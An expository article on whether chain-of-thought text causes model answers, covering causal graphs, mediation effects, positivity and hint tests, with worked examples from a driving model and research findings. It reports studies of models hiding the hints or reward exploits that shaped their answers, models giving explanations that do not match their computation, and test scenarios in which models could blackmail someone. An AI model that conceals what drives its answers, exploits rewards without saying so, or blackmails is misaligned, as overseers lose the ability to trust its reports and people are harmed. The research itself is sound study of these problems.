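# Causal mediation and confounding in chain-of-thought explanations of model predictions

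## What it means for reasoning text to cause an answer

Chain-of-thought reasoning is text that a language model writes before it gives its answer, such as the steps of an addition before the total. Models often answer better when they write it. Most readers take the text as the reason for the answer, which is a causal claim that can be false even when the text is sensible and the answer is right.

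Some self-driving systems run on a vision-language-action model (a driving VLA), which reads camera images, writes some reasoning and outputs a path for the vehicle. Suppose such a model writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and the car brakes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), who give this example sentence in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ask whether the path depends on the reasoning or merely accompanies it. The sentence may have helped to produce the braking, so that with a different sentence the car would have driven on. Or the model may have already picked out the pedestrian from the images, and that earlier computation led to both the sentence and the braking. The two cases look the same to a passenger, but an engineer who wants to stop the car from braking at shadows needs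 to know which it is, because correcting the reasoning will only help if the braking depends on it.

The images and the sentence may also both contribute to the braking, with the images perhaps accounting for most of the effect.

### How a model produces text and answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it: attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network processes the result. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the update for one token at layer l is

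h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the hidden state, a the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward network.

Attention lets each token's position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model converts the final hidden state at that position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text.

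Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this loop to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. Useful notes will build up on the board, but they need not record every calculation, and a visitor may misread them.

Reasoning and answer come out of the same loop. Write X for the question, C for the reasoning text and Y for the answer. The model produces C from X, and then Y from X and C together, so that the probability of the pair is

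p(C | X) × p(Y | X, C).

*CASE* (2026), a proposal for making reasoning more faithful, uses the same factorization with different letters. The X in the second factor is a problem because the question is still in the sequence when the model reaches the first token of its answer, and attention can reach it as easily as the reasoning. A driving model can attend to its camera images, V, just as easily. The answer can therefore depend on the question or the images without depending on the reasoning text at all.

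Levy and colleagues stress that only the tokens persist from one round to the next. A hidden common cause can still be present through to the answer, because the hidden states at the question's positions (H) depend only on the question. The model recomputes them identically in every round, or reuses a stored copy to save computation. Whatever H contains about the pedestrian is therefore available both when the model writes its first word of reasoning and when it determines the path.

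The architecture limits how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Within a forward pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers, and the only way to bring a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write it as a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. That is a good reason to expect the text of a long proof to help cause the answer. Deciding to brake for a pedestrian probably needs no such chain, so the argument doesn't settle whether the text causes that decision.

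### Terms from causal analysis

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. For example, rain lengthens a car's braking distance by making the road wet, so wetness is the mediator. If a roof kept the road dry, the same rain would not affect the braking distance.

A *confounder*, or common cause, influences two things and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, which is why the needle's movement predicts storms well.

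An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. If someone opens a barometer and pushes the needle to "storm", the weather doesn't change. Watching the needle for years would not have revealed that moving it has no effect on the weather. Setting the reasoning text to a chosen text c is usually written do(C = c).

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, a traveller who missed a train by a minute would have caught it by leaving home five minutes earlier. Nobody can rerun that morning to check, but a researcher can rerun a model with the same input and random draws and change one sentence of its reasoning.

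In the crosswalk example, the first reading makes the sentence C a mediator between the images V and the braking Y. The second makes the hidden states H a confounder of C and Y. One experiment is to keep the images and replace the sentence with "the crosswalk is empty". If the car brakes just as hard, the braking did not need the original sentence. If it drives on, the sentence probably mattered, although a sentence that contradicts the images may also disturb the model in ways an ordinary one would not.

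### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two separate, and two of their rules apply directly to reasoning text. Measures of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because people who need the explanation don't know how the model works and can judge only how convincing the explanation looks. The measures also should not depend on whether the answer is correct, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

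An explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer or causing that answer. Lindsey and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated that the sum was near 92, a parallel path worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation does not describe what the model did, and it cannot have caused the answer because it came afterward.

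Reasoning text that comes before an answer does not necessarily cause it. *Post-hoc rationalization* is reasoning text that justifies an answer already settled by other means, and H may settle the answer before C begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning begins, and report evidence that instruction-tuned models often have their answer by then. An early answer can still change during the reasoning, so predicting it from the hidden states does not by itself prove that the text has no effect.

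### Why the usual evidence falls short

Models get more answers right when they write reasoning text, and people who trust that text often cite this in its favor. The improvement shows that writing something changes the answers, but not what about the writing helps, because each extra token also gives the model another round of computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, improved performance on certain tasks.

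In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, with the steps of a standard search algorithm as the reasoning text. They trained other models on reasoning text swapped between mazes, so that it was unrelated to the maze being solved. These models did about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

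A similar experiment on school mathematics had a different result. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic word problems in which a program can check every step. Models trained on swapped reasoning still answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of their training, but most of those correct answers were on short problems. Their accuracy fell to 20% on problems of fifteen operations and to about 17% on problems longer than any in training, where a program that always answered zero would score about 15%. Models trained on proper reasoning scored between 58% and 83% on those longer problems. So relevant text seems to matter once a problem is long enough, much as Korbak and colleagues would predict, but it need not be a valid derivation. When the corruption was lighter, with only 10% of the tokens shuffled, accuracy stayed at the normal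 level even on the longest problems, although none of the model's own traces passed the check. All of these models are small and had no ordinary language training. The experiments show that a model can answer accurately without meaningful reasoning, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in large commercial models.

Agreement between text and answer is even weaker evidence that the text caused the answer, since a common cause can also produce agreement. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates sufficiency, where the text is enough to determine the answer, from necessity, where the model actually uses the text. If a driving model's reasoning ends in "so I will slow down", a reader can predict what the car will do next, but the model may have decided from the images without using the text. Of two driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested, the one that followed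 its stated direction more often was less influenced by its reasoning. AutoVLA steered to the side it had named in 187 of 202 scenes, but changing the content of its reasoning moved its path only a little. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly to such changes, but went the way it had stated in only 71 of 155 scenes.

Training largely guarantees that reasoning text sounds right, so sounding right is weak evidence that the text caused the answer. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute the convincing tone of models' explanations to the large amount of human writing in the training data and to later training on human feedback, neither of which checks an explanation against the computation behind it. Close reading is also an unreliable way to catch invalid reasoning. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues set, 31.6% of the correct answers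 from normally trained models came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid texts had flawless form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

Showing that an explanation helps its reader does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers.

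### Affecting the answer and describing how it came about

This literature often combines the claim that reasoning text affects the answer with the claim that the text truly describes how the model reached it. In an example from Levy and colleagues, only the first claim holds. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one from those before it by multiplying the list term by term with its own reverse and adding up the products. From 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 it gets 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. If the 14 is changed to 15, the next number comes out as 44. By the test of intervention, the written numbers cause the answer, but they do not explain it, because nothing in the list reveals the rule. The program could even write every number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the ten whenever it read them back. The list would affect the computation exactly as before,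 but anyone who read the 24 as a Catalan number would be wrong.

A model's written reasoning can lead to its answer while concealing where a crucial number came from. In another case from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but it cannot work out that cosine directly. The user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the internal trace showed that it had found this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. Anyone who continues from the written 0.8 will still arrive at 4. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* provides more direct evidence that reasoning text influences answers. The researchers took sentences written under the influence of a hint that the sentences never mentioned, and moved them into a prompt without the hint. The sentences still pushed a model towards the hinted answer.

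Researchers disagree about how much of this the word "faithful" should cover. *CASE* defines reasoning as faithful if the question influences the answer only through the text. This definition concerns only the route of influence, so the Catalan program with its coded list could meet it. Barez and colleagues also require that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that the text disclose every critical factor. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that a model can reason badly and report it truthfully, which makes soundness an odd requirement for faithfulness. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* relays an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the route from question through text to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The Catalan list shows why it is not sufficient. It may not be necessary either, because a model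 could in principle settle its answer in its hidden states and then write an honest account of how it did so. That account would be faithful under the plain definition, a match between explanation and process, but not under Barez and colleagues' criteria, because the answer does not depend on it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any text has to compress a computation spread over many parts of a network, so omitting a factor makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. This seems right for minor factors but is harder to accept for decisive ones. The crosswalk sentence can leave out the car's speed and still explain the braking fairly. But if the car braked because of the brake lights ahead, and would have done so even with the crosswalk empty, the sentence gives the wrong reason, however accurately it describes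 the pedestrian.

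## Causal graphs linking question, hidden state, reasoning text and answer

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. The strongest assumptions in a graph are its missing arrows, which rule out direct effects. For example, if a graph has no arrow from the crosswalk sentence to the braking, swapping the sentence while keeping the images the same should leave the braking unchanged.

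Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, compared four graphs for models that write reasoning text. Their variables are the instruction X, the reasoning text C and the answer Y. The instruction is the wording around a question, such as the task description, worked examples and hints. The researchers keep the question constant, so X in this table stands only for the instruction.

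| Graph | Arrows into the answer | Change C, keep X | Change X, keep C | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | from C | answer changes | no change | reasoning |
| Common cause | from X | no change | answer changes | explaining a belief it already has |
| Full connection | from both | answer changes | answer changes | a mixture |
| Isolation | from neither | no change | no change | answering from the question alone, or at random |

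Bao and colleagues treat the causal chain as the ideal, on the grounds that rational people solve hard problems this way.

### How a model gets its graph

The researchers tested for an arrow from C to Y by keeping the instruction and replacing the model's reasoning. They used either a correct worked solution, which four of the datasets supply, or a corrupted version of the model's own reasoning. They corrupted the reasoning by replacing digits with random ones in mathematical problems and by adding negations to the last third of the statements in logical problems. They tested for an arrow from X to Y by keeping the reasoning and changing the instruction. Either GPT-4 reworded the instruction for a new role, such as a chef or a detective, or the researchers added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

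They compared accuracy before and after with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that flipped between right and wrong and checks whether more flipped in one direction than chance would explain. They drew an arrow if at least one change was significant (p < 0.01).

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 74.2% right with its own reasoning, 100% when given correct solutions and 1.8% when given damaged ones. Changing the instruction moved its accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the model counts as a causal chain on this task, with the instruction affecting the answer through the reasoning. Six-digit addition was classed as a common cause, with the instruction affecting the reasoning and the answer separately. Neither correct nor damaged steps significantly changed the model's 78.2% accuracy, but a wrong hint in the instruction cut it to 22.8% even though the reasoning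 text stayed the same. Faulty steps came before a correct total in 65% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses and 74% of GPT-4's.

The full set covered GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on six tasks. Of the 24 model-task pairs, 10 were full connection, 5 were common cause, 5 were isolation and 4 were causal chains. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo but did not have more causal chains. Some kinds of training seemed to weaken the arrow from the reasoning text to the answer. In Mistral-7B, the average effect of changing the text was 0.204 for the base model, 0.179 after instruction tuning and 0.138 after further training on human preferences.

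These labels depend partly on the sample size and the choice of edits. A wrong hint lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by a significant 1.7 points on ProofWriter, a logic dataset with 600 questions in the sample, but a larger drop of 2.5 points on FOLIO, with 204 questions, was not significant. Bao and colleagues also tried mixing up names and reordering steps, but models typically responded by starting a new line of reasoning, so the researchers instead used damaged reasoning that the models would continue from. This is a sensible way to test the answer step, but it makes an arrow easier to find.

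The test may return the isolation graph even when the reasoning and the answer have a common cause. Suppose a model decides its answer from the question, writes reasoning to match, and is not swayed by hints. Its hidden belief (the information in H about which answer is right) then produces both C and Y, as in the second reading of the crosswalk example. But changing the text or the instruction would have no effect, and because the question is not a node in the graph, the test would return isolation. GPT-4's isolation result on two of the logic datasets could be a case of this.

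### Reasoning models

Several of the same researchers returned to the four graphs a year later in *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), adding models that write long exploratory thinking before a tidier explanation and an answer. They gave the thinking its own node, T, and tested whether it affects the answer when the explanation is held constant. They also divided each drop in accuracy by the largest drop possible, so that falls from 90% to zero and from 70% to zero both count as 100%.

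Causal chains made up 30% of the cases for five ordinary language models and 63% for five reasoning models. Among the reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each had chains on five of six tasks. QwQ-32B's developers trained it almost entirely by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, while DeepSeek-R1's developers combined this with other methods. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output each had chains on three of the six tasks, as did the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

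Fu and colleagues also followed single models through this kind of reinforcement learning. Over 2,000 steps, the number of tasks in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed a causal chain rose from one to four out of six. This was mostly because the instruction influenced its answers less. The average relative effect of a wrong hint fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, while the effect of damaged reasoning also fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The training therefore made this model harder to mislead but did not make its answers depend more on its reasoning text. In the base version, by contrast, the number of chains went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two, while the effect of damaged reasoning on arithmetic rose from 27% to 89%.

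A task can be labeled a causal chain in this sense even if its answers do not depend heavily on the text. Damaging DeepSeek-R1's explanations on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, lowered its accuracy only from 80.7% to 74.0%, but the task was labeled a causal chain because hints had no significant effect. On addition, damaged explanations lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%. A wrong hint also lowered it by 1.8 points, which was enough for addition to be labeled full connection, the less favorable label, even though the text mattered most on that task.

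The follow-up used only harmful edits, and its graphs differ from the originals for 7 of the 24 model-task pairs. GPT-4 on GSM8K changed from a causal chain to isolation because only the correct solutions had made a significant difference in the original study.

### Adding the hidden state

None of these graphs includes the hidden state H. For one fixed model and one fixed input, H does not bias the effect of the reasoning text on the answer, although it looks like a confounder because it can influence both. The text affects the answer through the hidden states that the model computes from it.

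The argument starts from how models produce tokens. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the process as a set of equations in which each token depends on the sequence so far and a fresh random draw, independent of all the others. Write U for the draws that go into the reasoning, W for those that go into the answer, and x for everything the model received, including any images. Then

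C = g(x, U)

H = h(x, C)

Y = k(H, W)

Suppose a researcher sets the text to c. The answer is then k(h(x, c), W). Now suppose the researcher only watches, and picks out the runs in which the model happened to write c. The answer in those runs is again k(h(x, c), W), and W has the same distribution as before because it is independent of the draws that led to c. So

P(Y = y | X = x, do(C = c)) = P(Y = y | X = x, C = c)

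for any text c that the model can write in response to x.

A hidden belief can still determine the answer, but the hidden states at the input's positions are the same in every run on that input, so they cannot make the text and the answer vary together. If the belief makes the car brake regardless of which sentence is sampled, the researcher will correctly find that the sentence has no effect. A belief that forms halfway through the reasoning does not confound the text and the answer either. It can differ between two runs on the same input only if the runs already differ in some token, because randomness enters only through the choice of tokens, and that token is part of C.

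For this to work, C has to be the whole text. If C is only the last sentence, earlier sentences may influence both it and the answer. The same problem arises if a company shows users a reasoning model's explanation but not the thinking before it. That thinking can vary from run to run and influence both the explanation and the answer, which makes it a common cause even when the input is fixed.

The equation describes averages over many runs, so a claim about one particular run needs a further assumption. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and sampling again shows what tends to follow "purple". Finding out what this run would have said after "purple" also requires the original random draws, and different samplers can give the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts. *Gumbel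 Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between interventions and counterfactuals.

### Where confounding does enter

Researchers usually pool many inputs, so the hidden states vary along with the questions, reasoning texts and answers. A belief encoded in the hidden state can then make the reasoning text and the answer agree by influencing both.

A hypothetical model must choose left or right in 1,000 scenes. Its hidden state encodes left in half of them and right in the other half. The reasoning text reports the encoded direction correctly 95% of the time, and the hidden state alone determines the answer.

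| | Text says left | Text says right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief is left | 475 | 25 | always left |
| Belief is right | 25 | 475 | always right |

The text and answer agree in 950 of the 1,000 scenes. The answer is left in 475 of the 500 scenes where the text says left (0.95), and in 25 of the 500 where the text says right (0.05), so the observed difference is 0.90. But if someone sets the text to "left" in every scene, the answer is left in half of them, and the same is true if they set it to "right". The effect of setting the text is therefore 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

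A very different model could produce the same observations. Suppose the model always states its belief in the text, then copies its answer from the text 95% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Text and answer again agree 95% of the time and the observed difference is again 0.90, but now the effect of setting the text is also 0.90. Data on text and answer alone could not distinguish the two models, however much was collected.

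Running the same scene many times would test the first model, in which the scene fixes the belief, so the text varies between runs but the answer never does. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used repeated runs to study the length of reasoning. Harder questions tend to bring longer texts and more mistakes, which would make length look harmful even if it had no effect. To correct for this, they generated 16 texts per question from each of ten reasoning models and subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness. Shorter texts still went with correct answers in most of the models. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also reports that harder questions need longer thinking, but that within one question the correct answers usually come with shorter thinking.

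Comparing texts for the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation, but it does not establish that length itself matters. The argument from the equations covers the exact string c, but people usually want to know about a property of the string, such as its meaning, and other properties vary with it. In repeated runs on the crosswalk scene, the texts that mention the pedestrian may also be longer and more often end in "so I will slow down". If only that clause affects the braking, mentioning the pedestrian will still appear to affect it.

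The GSM8K result from Bao and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A worked solution to a school math problem normally contains the final number, so GPT-3.5-Turbo could have reached 100% accuracy by copying it. Replacing the digits at random changes both the derivation and the final number, so the drop to 1.8% doesn't show which of them the model was using.

Adjusting for the other properties of a text is difficult. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The topic may affect both tone and reply time, so it needs to be adjusted for. Adjusting for the whole text would include the topic, but no two emails with exactly the same words differ in politeness, so there would be nothing to compare. Gui and Veitch instead reduce each text to two numbers, the reply times they would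 predict for it if it were polite and if it were rude. These numbers are meant to retain the relevant information about the topic without determining the tone.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, met the same dilemma when they had language models generate texts with a chosen feature strengthened, which tended to change other features too. A detailed numerical summary of the text revealed the chosen feature perfectly, while a cruder summary missed some of the unwanted changes. They removed the feature from the summary before adjusting, which improved the estimates in partly simulated data. Both remedies assume that the property of interest can be separated from the rest of the text. That assumption may often fail for reasoning text, since it is hard to mention a pedestrian entering the crosswalk without implying that the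 car should slow down.

Comparing separately trained models adds another common cause, because training affects both how a model writes and how it answers. A newer model may write longer texts and make fewer mistakes even if the extra length didn't help. Models also differ in style. Feng and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it spent more of its text reviewing earlier steps, while most of the other models did worse when they reviewed more. They therefore estimated correlations within each model and then looked for ones that recurred across models.

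The contrast between 30% and 63% in Fu and colleagues' results needs similar caution. Their ordinary models include two versions of Llama 2 from 2023, and they tested four of the five ordinary models on GSM8K but the reasoning models on MATH500, which is harder. Their before-and-after comparisons of a single model avoid most of these differences, so they are better evidence about reinforcement learning.

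### Positivity and deterministic decoding

The equation for a fixed input holds only for texts that the model can write in response to it. This condition is *positivity*:

P(C = c | X = x) > 0

Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, explain why estimates from observed data need positivity. Such estimates use the average outcome among cases with X = x and C = c, which is undefined if there are no such cases. The gap may be structural, meaning the combination cannot occur, or random, meaning it could occur but is missing from the sample. A statistical model can sometimes extrapolate across a random gap, but no statistical procedure can repair a structural one, so the researcher has to change the population or the question.

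Language models give every token some probability, so in principle they can produce almost any text. But many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, which sets the probability of the rest to zero. Even without this cutoff, any particular long text is rare. A sequence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. Because two runs seldom produce the same long text, researchers have to group texts by meaning, and length and wording can then confound the results again.

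An experimenter can get around the missing data by putting any text into the model's context. The resulting change in the model's answer is a real causal effect, but its response to text it would never have written may reveal little about how it normally uses its own reasoning.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning in test scenarios where the models could blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote, or took from other models or contexts, changed the rate of blackmail only a little. The researchers also sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Part of the difference may come from other content in the sampled sentences, since two sentences that both express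 doubt can differ in many other ways.

Deterministic decoding is an extreme failure of positivity. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the text is a function of the input alone, C = g(x), and every other text has probability 0. Running the crosswalk scene repeatedly would give the same sentence and the same braking each time, which provides no evidence about whether they are connected. Comparing different scenes restores the variation, but also the confounding. Bao and colleagues ran all their experiments at temperature zero, so their evidence about the arrow from text to answer comes entirely from the texts they substituted.

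Even at temperature zero, real systems can give different outputs for the same prompt, because small rounding differences can change which token scores highest. In an experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B processed a prompt once alone and once in a batch of eight copies, and the two outputs diverged at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across hardware and batch settings with a standard deviation of up to 9%. Higher numerical precision nearly eliminated the variation. This variation is a poor substitute for sampling, because the probability of each text under it is unknown. The same hardware conditions may also affect both text and answer, which would make them a common cause, though probably a weak one.

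Sampling at a higher temperature makes the text vary, but the answer may stay the same. When Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B screens résumés, they ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight prompts on which its decisions varied, with an average of 46% "yes" answers. Their method needs this variation. Text that sways a close decision may have little effect when the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

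## Splitting an effect into a direct part and a part carried by the text

An arrow in a causal graph shows that one variable affects another, but not by how much. In 10 of the 24 model-task pairs that Bao and colleagues tested, the answer depended on both the instruction and the reasoning text. The text might carry nearly all of the instruction's influence in one of those pairs and almost none in another. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to measure how much of the instruction's effect is direct and how much passes through the text.

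### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a researcher adds to the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks it is B. The model now writes different reasoning and chooses B more often. The hint may have worked through the reasoning text, by leading the model to write an argument for B and then follow it. It may also have worked directly, because the model can still attend to the sentence about the professor when it produces its answer.

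Write x0 for the prompt without the hint and x1 for the prompt with it, and c0 and c1 for the texts that the model writes in response to each. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, B, when the model has prompt x and text c in front of it. Only two of the four combinations occur naturally, but a researcher can create the other two by moving a text from one prompt to the other. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

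| | Text written without the hint (c0) | Text written with the hint (c1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint (x0) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint (x1) | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, defined three effects that apply here:

Total effect = p(x1, c1) − p(x0, c0) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

Natural direct effect = p(x1, c0) − p(x0, c0) = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25

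Natural indirect effect = p(x0, c1) − p(x0, c0) = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

In practice researchers average these differences over many questions and, if they sample the texts, over many texts as well.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.55, which leaves 0.15 of the total unexplained. This remainder is an interaction. The hint raises the probability of B by 0.25 when it accompanies the old text but by 0.40 when it accompanies the new one. Perhaps the new text casts doubt on A without settling on B, and the professor's opinion then decides the matter. The formula for the interaction, which appears in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* and comes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, is

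p(x1, c1) − p(x0, c1) − p(x1, c0) + p(x0, c0) = 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.15

The interaction cannot be assigned to either route alone. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an extreme case, borrowed from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) notes that statisticians often treat the interaction as a nuisance, and argues that it can be informative in its own right.

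Estimating one effect by subtracting the other from the total can hide the interaction, because the remainder includes it. Here, subtracting the direct effect gives 0.45 for the text instead of 0.30, and subtracting the indirect effect gives 0.40 for the direct route instead of 0.25. Pearl proved that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in linear models, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the effects of two strong influences toward the same answer overlap. If the hint and the new text could each raise the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.90 alone, and together raised it to 0.95, the direct and indirect effects would each be 0.80 and the interaction would be −0.75.

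The word "natural" means that the text is the one the model would have written for that prompt, not one the researcher picked. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient takes no aspirin, as they would without the drug, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not they take the drug, the drug works, so this *controlled* direct effect is not zero.

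Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a language model, a researcher can run both versions of a question and swap the texts. But positivity requires each text to have some chance of occurring with the other prompt. A model would almost never write "since the professor favors B" in response to a prompt that mentions no professor, so moving that text there comes close to violating positivity.

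### Hint tests

Most research on hints uses a *hint test*, which does not swap reasoning texts between prompts. A researcher asks a question with and without a cue that points to some answer and keeps the cases in which the model switched to that answer. A person or another model then judges whether the reasoning text mentions the cue. If it doesn't, the researcher counts the text as unfaithful.

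Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they reordered the answer options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

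Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's or expert's opinion and an answer hidden in the code for grading the response. The questions came from MMLU (general academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reviewing these results in *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) notes that the texts that left the hint out tended to be longer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made models mention hints modestly more often, then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

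Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was lowest for a claim that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and highest for information from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

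DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges applied different criteria, and the model may have changed between the tests. The measured rate depends a good deal on the judge. On the same texts, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models gave 82.6%. For hints giving a professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. A keyword search counts any text that states the professor's opinion, even if the text then dismisses it.

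The figures also depend on which text the judge reads. Using keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking traces and 28.6% of the final responses that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A hint test establishes a total effect and checks whether the text mentions the hint, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect is direct and how much is carried by the text. A model can follow a hint through its text without mentioning it, or mention the hint and still take the answer directly from the prompt. Some switches may also not be due to the hint's content, since any added sentence can change the reasoning and so the answer, and Young ran each version of a question only once. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead of the hint would show how often answers move to the hinted option anyway.

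### The case against reasoning text as an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues use the hint results to argue that nobody should treat reasoning text as an explanation without further checks. They also point to silent corrections, in which a model makes a mistake in the text and then uses the right value anyway. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and later add 13 to the other two sides. The written steps would give a different answer, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than the text. Finally, they cite cases where a model leaves a shortcut out of its account, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method.

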